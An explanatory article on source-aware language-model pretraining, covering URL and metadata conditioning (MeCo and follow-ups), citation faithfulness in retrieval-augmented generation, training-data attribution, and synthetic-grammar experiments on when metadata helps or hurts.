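# Source-aware pretraining: teaching language models where their knowledge came from

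## What a language model keeps and loses of where a text came from

Source-aware training is a family of methods that give a language model information about the origin of its training text, or train the model to produce that information. A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given the words so far. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages, and usually include only the text of each document. The web address, publisher, author and date are lost unless the text happens to mention them. Source-aware methods restore some of this information by placing a web address in front of each document, attaching an identifier that the model learns to cite, or adding a tag that stands for a whole dataset.

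The first and largest stage of building a model is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Software first cuts every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one, and the training program compares this with the token that really follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true token received. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ the total is

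−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The loss is about 0.1 when the model assigns the true token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it assigns a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, to reduce the loss slightly. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold a great deal of information about the world, because that information helps predict text.

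The formula has no term for a source. A web address affects the loss only if someone includes it in the training sequence. Developers normally leave addresses out, even though most large training collections derive from Common Crawl, an open repository of web pages that records them. One practical reason is that people type their questions without an address in front, so training text with addresses would differ from the input the model receives in use.

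Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, illustrate the loss of source information with documents about Tim Cook, the long-time head of Apple. They include a meme with the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore", a biography, an interview and a financial report. In ordinary pretraining, a token of the joke counts as much as a token of the financial report. Gao and colleagues conclude that language models process all content "as equivalent samples", where a human reader would adjust to the source. That is true of the training loss but too strong as a description of the finished model, since a meme and a financial report differ in nearly every line, and a model can pick up the difference from the wording.

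Wording does not always show where a text came from, though. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, write that a model asked when the school year starts will answer September, which is right for the United States and wrong for Australia, India and Japan. The training text probably contained the right answer for each country. But a local newspaper has little reason to tell its readers which country they live in, so once the address is removed, the text no longer shows which country its answer applies to.

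### Three ways a source can enter training

A developer can use the source as a condition by putting it before the document. The model then learns p(x | s), the probability of the text x given its source s. Gao and colleagues do this with web addresses and exclude the address from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict the address and can only use it as context.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the same arrangement on news articles, with the address, country and continent in front of each. They then asked models questions whose correct answer differs between two countries, and counted how often a model's preference moved towards the local answer for both countries. With the country named in the prompt, a model with three billion parameters (weights) switched on 24.1% of the pairs if it had been pretrained with these labels, and 21.4% if it had not. So most of the switching came from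 naming the country in the prompt, and pretraining with the labels added 2.7 percentage points.

A source can also be a prediction target, so the model learns p(s | x), the probability of a source given the text. The source then comes after the document and counts in the loss. Because the model works from left to right, a label at the end cannot help it predict the document. Training on it can only encourage the model to extract, as it processes the document, whatever identifies the source. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels placed before and after the document in otherwise similar training runs, using addresses, topics and quality scores. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) used document identifiers as targets so that the model could later cite them.

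Finally, the source can be a hidden feature, which nobody supplies and the model infers from style and content. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. If a corpus mixes text from many sources, the best possible prediction of the next token is

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σₛ p(s | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, s).

The equation averages the next-word probabilities for each source, weighted by how probable that source is given the text so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in five about Tim Cook is a meme and the rest are business reports, and that "lol" opens one meme in 50 but only one report in 10,000. Seeing "lol" at the start raises the odds of a meme by a factor of 200, from 1 to 4 to 50 to 1, so a good predictor should now give jokes a high probability. Ordinary next-token training therefore rewards a model for identifying the kind of document it is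 in. However, the equation describes an ideal predictor and does not prove that a trained network computes anything like this sum.

Evidence that models infer sources has grown. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that a model infers what kind of agent wrote a text, such as a broadcaster like the BBC with its formal style and its beliefs, and continues the text as that agent would. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that by late 2026 leading models could name the human author of many texts from a single sample, without web access or a list of candidates. Having an AI paraphrase the text only partly prevented this, because clues in the content survived. A model can thus recover much of the source information that the data pipeline discarded, at least for writers with a recognisable style or subject.

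The choice among these arrangements determines what the user can do with the source. If the source is a condition, the user can set it by writing an address in front of a question. If it is a target, the user can ask for it as part of the answer. If it is a hidden feature, it still shapes the answer, but the user can't set it, ask for it, or tell that it did.

### Three questions about a source

The question "Where does this come from?" has at least three meanings, and a method that answers it in one sense may be useless for the others.

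Asking where a model's knowledge came from can mean asking which document caused it to learn a fact, so that without that document in its training it would not give the answer. Often no single document is responsible. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training of OLMo, a model with public training data, and tracked the probability of the correct words. The probability rose a little each time the model encountered a fact and fell again between encounters. A model retains a fact when many of these small gains, spread over many pages, add up.

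The passages that most influence a model's answer do not necessarily state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the text behind the answers of an eight-billion-parameter model. Their method compares the change in the weights that a training passage would cause with the change that would make the answer more probable. An old keyword-ranking formula that ignores the model was better at finding passages that state the fact, but their method was better at finding passages that raised the answer's probability after one more training step. Some of these passages only reinforced which names are common or what type of answer fits the question. The gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact narrowed as models grew and trained on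 more text, so it may be smaller in today's systems.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the model's output, while contributive attribution finds training data that caused it, which may be a different text.

The question can also be about what kind of source a text resembles, which is p(s | x) again. This measures only resemblance, so a model may class a skilful parody of a financial report as a financial report. It may also correctly class a passage as encyclopedic even though the passage was written yesterday and played no part in training. Resemblance also misleads people who are looking for a text's origin. To guard against this, *DataDignity* (2026) built a test from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and added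 decoys that keep an article's topic but omit the facts needed for the answer, so a method that goes by topic alone will pick the decoys.

It can also mean how reliable the source is, that is, how often its claims are true. Recognising the publisher, however skilfully, can't settle this. One has to compare the claims with the facts, or at least with other sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge the information put in front of them, found the task hard for models. It gives as a likely reason that models rarely see several documents on the same subject side by side during training. The persona hypothesis also leaves open whether what a model has learned about truthful authors concerns truth or only the surface features of how they write.

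### Memory, retrieval and what a citation shows

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. Many products add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these external citations. An internal citation names a document from the training corpus, and the model produces it from its weights without searching.

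An external citation does not show what the model learned in training. The model may have taken the answer from the cited page, which was in its prompt, and its weights may or may not hold the same fact. Or it may have answered from its weights, for example that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cited a retrieved page that supports the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish a correct citation, whose page supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose page also helped cause it. The reader cannot tell from the output whether a correct citation is also faithful. The paper calls citing a page to fit an existing answer post-rationalisation, and in its experiment this accounted for up to 57% of citations.

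A later experiment, reported in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), tested whether a model took a claim from the retrieved passages or from memory. The researchers chose a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that then gave the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. Automatic checks of whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at identifying these claims.

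The exact rates deserve little weight. For the largest Qwen model tested, the share rose from 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off to 17.6% when it was more than a century off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. In about a quarter of the recorded cases, the same model gave a more transparent answer that included both values and an objection to the source. Still, the failure also appears elsewhere. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, and that further training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce that rate.

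Internal citations at least refer to the right source, the training corpus. Without special training, they have been poor. Huang and colleagues quote studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86% or more of the references they gave from memory. Even a good internal citation may only corroborate a statement. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues scores a citation by whether the document supports the statement or matches the reference document for the question, and neither shows that the model learned the fact from that document. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a corpus in which each fact appears in exactly one document. On the open web, thousands of pages repeat the same fact, so a page that supports a statement may not be where the model learned it.

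### Two hopes

Some researchers expect source-aware models to be more honest about uncertainty. A model that registers where a claim came from might state confidently what it learned from a financial report, hedge what it learned from a meme, and say when it has no source. *The SMeL Test* describes training with document metadata as a promising way to improve how models judge sources. Ordinary models are uneven at judging their own answers. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data are public, whether their own answers were right. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, judged correctly in 80% to 84% of cases when the questions came from its training text, but in only 53% to 55% when they concerned events after its release, little better than a coin toss. The smallest did the reverse, judging correctly in about 30% of cases on familiar material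 and over 60% on the new events, so familiarity with a subject does not by itself produce good self-assessment. The questions about new events were also unusually hard, because Ye and colleagues kept only those that all three sizes had failed in open-ended form.

The other hope is that such models are easier to audit. Someone investigating a false statement, a leak of personal data or a breach of copyright wants to trace the output to the training text behind it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) points out that access to a model's weights does not bring access to its training data, and that a developer who names Common Crawl as a source has not said which pages were used or how they were processed. Developers can also disclose less from one release to the next. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed named sources with their proportions, but later Llama reports gave only broader descriptions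 or categories. If a model could name the training documents behind its answers, an investigator with access to the corpus would have specific pages to check.

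## Putting the web address in front of each training document

The web address is the easiest source information to restore, because the crawler that fetched a page has already recorded it. In a method called MeCo (Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown), Gao and colleagues put the address in front of each document for most of pretraining and left it out near the end. On a set of standard tests, a model trained this way did as well as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Later experiments support the claim that addresses can speed up training, although one group tried MeCo itself and found no gain.

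### How MeCo works

The training program first shortens the address to the domain name. For the Wikipedia page on Bill Gates, it keeps "en.wikipedia.org" and drops the part that identifies the page. It then writes "URL: en.wikipedia.org", leaves a blank line, and adds the document's text. All English Wikipedia pages get the same line, so the label identifies the site but not the document.

The web address serves only as context and is excluded from the loss. In preliminary runs, Gao and colleagues also tried including it in the loss, and test scores fell slightly.

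Training sequences have a fixed length, here 8,192 tokens, so the program packs several documents into each one. A transformer's attention mechanism lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so a recipe could draw on an unrelated football report earlier in the sequence. Gao and colleagues blocked attention between documents and made every sequence begin with a new document. Blocking made training a model with 1.6 billion parameters 25% faster. It also raised the ordinary model's average score from 55.0 to 55.7, while the MeCo model's score barely changed, from 56.6 to 56.7, perhaps because the address already helps a model ignore unrelated text. The main comparison used blocking for both models, so it measured MeCo against the stronger of the two baselines.

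For the first 90% of training, every document begins with its web address. In the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without the address, because it will receive plain text in use. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, continues down the same curve during the cooldown, and the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the changes, keeps the statistics it has built up. In the main experiments, the cooldown used documents the model had not seen before.

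### The main experiment

Gao and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a web corpus already filtered by a quality classifier to remove most of the weaker pages. They tested it on ten benchmarks of school science, common sense and general knowledge, giving five worked examples before each question (five-shot) and no web address. The MeCo model averaged 56.7 and the ordinary model 55.7. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens also reached 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data and 1,536 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip instead of 2,304. Running the classifier again and keeping the best 70% of documents gave an average of only 56.0.

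Most of the gain comes from two of the ten benchmarks, though. Summed over all ten, it is 10 points, with 5.2 from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 3.3 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The other eight add only 1.5 points in total, and MeCo did worse than ordinary training on three of them. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens gained slightly more overall, 10.2 points, with only 6.4 from the same two benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, it scored 37.1 against MeCo's 36.3. The two models tie on average, but a different choice of benchmarks could easily have broken the tie, so the "33% less data" figure applies only to these ten.

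MeCo also did not make the model better at predicting text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the ordinary model trained on 80 billion more tokens. The extra data improved both perplexity and test scores, whereas the addresses improved only test scores. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which perplexity was also a poor guide to test results.

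Gao and colleagues trained only one model for each setting because pretraining is expensive, so the one-point gain could be due to chance. To estimate the noise, they took the ordinary model at 90% of its training and finished training it three times on different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a much smaller spread than the gain. But because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training, they don't show how much two models would differ if they had started from different random weights or been trained on all their documents in a different order.

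The other settings are more reassuring. MeCo gained at every size and on every corpus that Gao and colleagues tried:

| Parameters | Corpus | Tokens | Ordinary | MeCo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
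| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |

If addresses made no difference, all six comparisons would show gains only about once in 64 tries, so together they are better evidence than any single row. Gao and colleagues see signs that larger models benefit more, but it would be hard to draw a trend from their results. The gains at the four sizes rise and then fall, and the largest model had half the data and a lower learning rate because its training was unstable.

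### Why training ends with plain text

A model trained only on documents with addresses in front performs worse when tested without them. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the average score fell to 50.3, more than five points below ordinary training. The score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, but only from 74.3 to 72.9 on PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

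Mixing in some plain text throughout training works almost as well as a separate cooldown. When Gao and colleagues put addresses on 90% of the data throughout training and none on the other 10%, the model scored 56.4, compared with 56.7 for MeCo. Most of the benefit therefore comes from including some plain text, and little, if any, from saving it for the end. The length of the cooldown matters somewhat. A cooldown lasting 20% of training gave 56.8, about the same as 10%, but one lasting 30% gave 56.2.

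Mixing has the practical advantage that a developer can stop training at any point and have a model that works without addresses. With MeCo, every intermediate model needs its own cooldown first, so Gao and colleagues had to train each one they tested on an extra 16 billion tokens of plain text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) therefore chose mixing for the next large set of experiments, in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*.

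### Which labels speed up training

In those experiments, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They compared three labels: the full web address, a classifier's score for educational value, and a pair of categories for topic and format. The score took only three values in this corpus, while the 24 topics and 24 formats allowed 576 combinations. The label sat between two special marker tokens and appeared again whenever a long document continued into another sequence.

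With five worked examples per question, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8 over nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without the worked examples, the gain nearly disappeared. The model with addresses matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion training tokens, 40% fewer than the ordinary model used. Replacing the address with quality scores gave 46.6, and replacing it with topic and format gave 46.7, so neither helped. Keeping the markers but leaving out the address also gave 46.7, which shows that the benefit came from the address itself.

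Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also trained a model with MeCo's schedule, 90% with addresses and then 10% without. It scored 46.7, no better than ordinary training. They name the different data, model and test software as possible reasons. The learning rate may also have contributed. It peaked at 0.0003 in their runs and at 0.003 in most of Gao and colleagues' runs, and in both cases it fell to a tenth of the peak by the end. Their cooldown therefore changed the weights much less, perhaps too little for the model to adapt to plain text. This explanation is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it. The independent evidence so far supports putting addresses in front of documents, but not MeCo's schedule, which made the practice well known.

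The two groups also got different results with topic labels. Gao and colleagues found that topics worked almost as well as addresses, with an average of 56.6, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found no benefit. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi took their topics from a fixed list, whereas Gao and colleagues used a language model to write a two- or three-word description of each document, such as "technology leader biography". Generating these descriptions took about as much computing time as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

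In *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up with the same model size, corpus and mixing, Fan and colleagues tested whether this difference in detail explained the results. They used the same quality classifier but kept more of its output, a two-digit number between 25 and 50 instead of a single digit from 3 to 5. They also had a language model describe topic and format in free wording. And they tried every label both before and after the document. The ordinary model again averaged 46.7, and the labelled models scored as follows:

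| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

These numbers are more reliable than those of the two earlier papers, because the score for every setting that beat the ordinary model is the mean of three training runs. Both detailed labels helped when placed in front of the document, and neither coarse label did. Models trained with the two-digit quality score or the address matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens, and those trained with the freely worded label matched it after 80 billion. So the claim that only addresses speed up training was too broad, though it was right about the labels in the first paper, whose quality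 scores and topics were too coarse to help.

The variants that Gao and colleagues tried fit this explanation. The full address gave 56.8, about the same as the domain name, while the ending alone, such as "org", gave 56.2. They also tried keeping the names of only the most frequent 2% of sites, which account for 65% of the data, and writing "unknown" for the rest. This gave 56.3, so the names of small sites matter too. Replacing each name with a random string worked as well as using the name.

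Still, the number of different labels can't by itself explain which metadata helps. A label with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information. That maximum is 1.6 bits for the three-valued quality score, 4.7 bits for the 26 values of the two-digit score, and 9.2 bits for the 576 combinations of topic and format. If the number of labels were all that mattered, the combinations would have beaten the two-digit score, but they had no effect. The results support only a narrower claim, that for a given kind of label, the more detailed version works better in front of the document. Fan and colleagues say they lack a clear understanding of why metadata works.

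They also tested parts of the address separately. The domain name alone gave 47.2, and the part after it, which often contains words from the page's title, gave 46.9. Both scores are below the full address's 47.7, so the two parts seem to supply different information. Gao and colleagues, however, had found almost no difference between the domain name and the full address. The opening "https" gave no benefit (46.6), even though the model directed much of its attention there.

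The address helped less when it was combined with a quality score. In the first paper, adding the coarse quality score to the address lowered the average from 47.8 to 46.1, below ordinary training. Adding topic and format instead lowered it to 46.7, and adding all three lowered it to 46.0. Those extra labels had not helped on their own, so Fan and colleagues later combined the address with the two-digit quality score, which had helped. The model learned faster at first, then lost its lead and finished at about the level of a model without metadata. One possible explanation, from the first paper, is that the groups a model forms from addresses differ from the groups that the other labels impose, so the signals conflict. Nobody has yet shown that this happens.

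### Labels after the document and labels without content

A label after the document does count in the loss, so the model has to learn to predict it. Fan and colleagues hoped this would push the model to keep a useful summary of the text in its internal activations. Models trained with the best of these labels, either topic and format in free wording or the three-valued quality score, needed 80 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. This saved 20 billion tokens, half as many as the best labels in front.

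Here the coarse quality score worked better than the detailed one, whereas the detailed score worked better in front of the document. The model trained with the detailed, two-digit score predicted it very accurately, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this used too much of the model's capacity. As evidence, they report that a classifier could identify a document's quality slightly better from this model's activations than from those of the model trained with the coarse score, but could identify its topic less well.

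The scores give this explanation little support, because a general loss of other skills should show up on more than one benchmark. The two-digit model's shortfall comes almost entirely from Social IQA, a benchmark about social situations, where it scored 36.5 and the three-valued model scored 40.6. If the two models had scored the same there, the two-digit model would have had the higher average, 47.2 against 47.1.

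Fan and colleagues then tried labels that carry no information about the document. They added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put them, in the same order, in front of 90% of the training sequences. Because these tokens come first and the model processes text from left to right, their internal representations are the same for every document. Only how much later tokens attend to them can vary. The model still averaged 47.1, a gain of 0.4 points, while empty markers without the five tokens had produced no gain.

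To find out how the model used the tokens, Fan and colleagues gave it synthetic documents of low, medium and high quality and measured its attention to each token. The patterns differed between quality levels, and the model attended much less to the fourth token in high-quality documents. The patterns did not differ as clearly between topics or formats. The model had apparently learned to sort text by quality without any labels. Some of the gain from real labels may therefore also come from having extra tokens to attend to, rather than from the information about the source.

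### Experiments and models from 2026

Work from 2026 has extended the method to other labels and larger models, usually with changes that make the results hard to compare directly with MeCo's. The news models of Mukherjee and colleagues, each trained on 41.9 billion tokens, come closest to a replication. At every size from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, the models with labels needed fewer training tokens to reach a given perplexity than those without. MeCo had not improved perplexity, and the results probably differ because Mukherjee and colleagues also supplied the labels during the test. Their own analysis suggests that labels at test time contributed more than training with them did.

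In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) started from the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model and trained it on another 8 billion tokens. A small language model used each document's text and address to label its type of source (such as "academic" or "personal"), its type of content (such as "news" or "textbook"), and how long its information was likely to stay valid. Without labels in the prompt, the model's average on ten benchmarks rose from 52.4 to 53.5. The same amount of ordinary training on the same text lowered the average to 51.6, which is 1.9 points below the result with labels.

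This is some evidence against the explanation by detail, because the three labels allow 440 combinations, fewer than the 576 that gave no gain in the Fan experiments. It also doesn't support the idea that labels add up, since leaving out any one of the three lowered the score by between 0.02 and 0.16 points, too little to tell from noise. Li and colleagues also trained models of 300 and 600 million parameters from scratch and report about 30% faster convergence, based partly on a lower training loss. A label from a model that has already read the document makes the text easier to predict, so some of that lower loss comes directly from the label rather than from better learning.

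The biggest savings in computation come from labels that describe a document's quality rather than its origin. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to rate documents for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, then put an overall grade from "low" to "high", or a short written critique, in front of the text. They trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, with grades only on the mathematics and code, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. When they continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, the labels reduced computation by a factor of up to 2.8, after counting the computation used by the judge.

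Cui and colleagues' five-level grade helped when they also put a grade in front of the test questions, but without one their model did about as well as an ordinary model. The ordinary model could also have a grade in its prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain the gain. *Beyond URLs* found no benefit from such coarse labels, but it mainly tested quality labels with no label in the prompt. Coarse labels can evidently teach a model to separate good text from bad, but the user then has to ask for good text. MeCo's gain, in contrast, remains when the prompt has no web address.

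At least one large released model was trained with source information in front of its text. The Chinese company StepFun describes the method in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its technical report on a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. Pretraining covered more than 17 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as MeCo's main experiment. Each training example began with a readable line that gave the content type, language, domain and source. The appendix on this method gives faster training as the motive but includes no comparison with a model trained without the line, so the size of the benefit at this scale is unknown. Unlike MeCo, the appendix describes no cooldown, and StepFun counted the line in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens. After that, the line stayed in place but no longer counted, because StepFun assumed the model had learned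 to use it.

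## Why the address helps and when it hurts

A web address gives a model readable words, such as "wikipedia", and also marks which documents come from the same site. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using one string per site. The model trained with these codes averaged 56.7 on the ten benchmarks, the same as with real names and one point more than with ordinary training. Grouping documents by site was therefore enough to produce the gain, and the readable words added nothing measurable.

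This result rules out the explanation that the model benefits from recognising the name of a trustworthy site, because a random code has no reputation. The model could still learn what a site is like from the documents that follow its code, but most sites provide few documents to learn from. Roughly 98% of sites in the DCLM corpus supply a hundred or fewer, and even Wikipedia, the largest, supplies only about 0.25% of the total. Much of the benefit seems to come from the big sites. When Gao and colleagues named only the largest 0.2% of sites, which hold 42% of the text, and wrote "unknown" for the rest, the model still scored 56.4.

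The groups don't have to be websites either. Topic labels that a language model wrote, such as "gaming forum", group pages from different sites, yet the model trained with them scored 56.6. Address endings such as "org", which group many unrelated sites, gave only 56.2.

It is odd that such different groupings work about equally well. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes some experiments, compares three ways of dividing the same documents: by source, by similarity of meaning, and by the changes they would cause in a model's weights. The three divisions differ substantially, so there is no single natural grouping for a label to reveal. Either many groupings are useful, or part of the gain doesn't depend on the grouping. Giving each document the address of a randomly chosen site would help distinguish these explanations, but Gao and colleagues didn't include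 this among the seven kinds of label they compared.

Real names may also matter for tasks outside the ten benchmarks. In the news corpus of Mukherjee and colleagues, 42.7% of the addresses contain an explicit country code, usually in the ending. An ending such as ".au" connects a small Australian newspaper to other Australian sites, and a random code for each site would remove that connection. MeCo's benchmarks mostly test science and common sense, where the connection helps little.

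### Two explanations and how to separate them

Gao and colleagues offer two preliminary explanations. The first is that the model learns to prioritise text from useful sites or topics, which improves its training data mixture. They cite an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which putting a special token in front of useful documents helped a model memorise them. The second is that labels help the model organise its internal representation of the corpus better, even without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

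The random codes fit both explanations, since a model can learn which codes tend to precede useful text. But if prioritising is responsible, labels should help most on a corpus with a lot of poor text, and the model should remember a fact from a good site better than an equally frequent fact from a bad one. If organisation is responsible, labels should help even when all the text is good, and it should be easier to read a document's topic or style from the model's activations.

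DCLM is what remains of RefinedWeb after a quality filter, so if prioritising explains MeCo's gains, they should be smaller on DCLM. They were slightly larger there than on RefinedWeb. Each setting had only one run, so this is only slight evidence against prioritising.

*Step 3.5 Flash* gives a simpler reason for putting labels in front: they reduce uncertainty about the coming text, which makes the next token easier to predict. This is true while the label is there, but it doesn't explain why a model should be better once the label is gone. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained one model with only the part of the address after the domain name. Its training loss fell almost as fast as with the full address, probably because the model could copy words from the label into its predictions, but it did barely better than an ordinary model on the benchmarks.

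### Hidden rules in an artificial language

Nobody knows exactly what a real web address reveals about its document. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by training models on artificial text whose hidden structure they had chosen themselves. They generated the text with context-free grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. These grammars are called "context-free" because each rule applies to its symbol whatever the neighbouring symbols are.

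Each string began as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, the program replaced every symbol with two or three new ones, which gives strings of 32 to 243 symbols. A hidden switch selected one of two lists of rules for each round, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The switch settings served as the metadata. Like a website's house style, they shape the whole text without appearing in it.

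A smaller, invented grammar shows what a model has to learn. The start symbol becomes AA, and a switch with two equally common settings determines what each A can become. In setting 0, each A becomes 00 or 01 with equal probability, and in setting 1 it becomes 01 or 11. Setting 0 can produce 0000, 0001, 0100 and 0101, and setting 1 can produce 0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111.

Suppose the prompt is just the symbol 0. All four strings from setting 0 begin this way, but only two of the four from setting 1 do, so the probability of setting 0 is now 2/3. In setting 0 the next symbol is 1 half of the time, and in setting 1 it is always 1. The correct prediction is

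p(next is 1) = 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

A model that has learned the rules but doesn't use the prompt to infer the switch setting would give each setting a probability of 1/2 and arrive at 3/4. If the prompt is 00, only setting 0 is possible. This evidence is clear enough that even a model with little training in identifying the setting can use it.

This is the same weighted average as for a corpus of mixed sources, with switch settings in place of sources. Higuchi and colleagues use it to explain what labels do. A label that states the setting makes it easier to learn the rules for each setting, because the model doesn't have to work out which strings belong together. But the label also removes the need to recognise the setting from the text, so the model learns to do that only from strings without a label.

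Half of the training strings came with labels and half with blank tokens in their place. Four versions of a 12-layer model received labels for none, one, three or all five of the switches. Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models unlabelled strings and trained linear probes, simple classifiers on the models' activations, to predict the switch settings. After five symbols, the probes did about as well as chance for the models trained with three or five labels, and clearly better for the model trained without any. After 50 or 100 symbols, this difference had mostly disappeared.

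The models also had to complete unlabelled strings, and a program checked whether the result obeyed the rules. The share of valid strings depended heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Switches labelled in training | 1 symbol | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
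| 5 | 0% | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five symbols, labels for three or more switches ruined the completions. With 25 or 50 symbols, labels for one or three switches helped by about two to seven points, though repeated runs typically varied by two or three points. Labels for all five switches never helped much at any length.

The collapse at five symbols is hard to reconcile with another result. On unlabelled strings, all four models had practically the same loss at every position that Higuchi and colleagues report, for instance 0.8867 or 0.8866 at position 5. A model whose completions nearly always break the rules must be giving too much probability to impossible symbols somewhere, which should raise its loss. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of the rules offsets worse recognition of the switches. That could keep the average loss the same, but it hardly explains how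 two models with nearly equal losses at each of these positions produce 81% and 0% valid strings.

The completion test may be partly responsible. Its prompts came from the pooled rules of all the grammars, so a prompt could combine rules that never occurred together in training, and very short prompts offer few distinct cases. The probes avoid this problem because they used strings from single grammars, but a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. It is reasonably clear, then, that labels made the hidden rules harder to read from short prompts, but less clear how much this harms a model's predictions.

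When Higuchi and colleagues also supplied the labels at test time, the loss was much lower. Without labels at test time, the labelled models predicted symbols no better than the ordinary one, and their calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) was about the same.

### Short and long prompts in ordinary language

The tests of Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi on real web text show a similar dependence on the prompt. They ran the same nine benchmarks with no worked examples and with five, and in neither case did the prompt contain a label:

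| Label during training | No examples | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 | +0.9 |
| Quality score, 3 values | 45.8 | 46.6 | +0.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.3 | 46.7 | +0.4 |
| Web address, MeCo's schedule | 46.2 | 46.7 | +0.5 |

On average, the worked examples did not help the ordinary model, but they helped all four models in the table that had trained with labels. Without the examples, three of those four scored 0.4 to 0.9 points below the ordinary model. Three further models, trained with combinations of labels, also scored below it. This is what one would expect from the grammar study. A bare question gives few clues about what kind of text it belongs to, and a model that always had the label in training has had less practice at picking up those clues.

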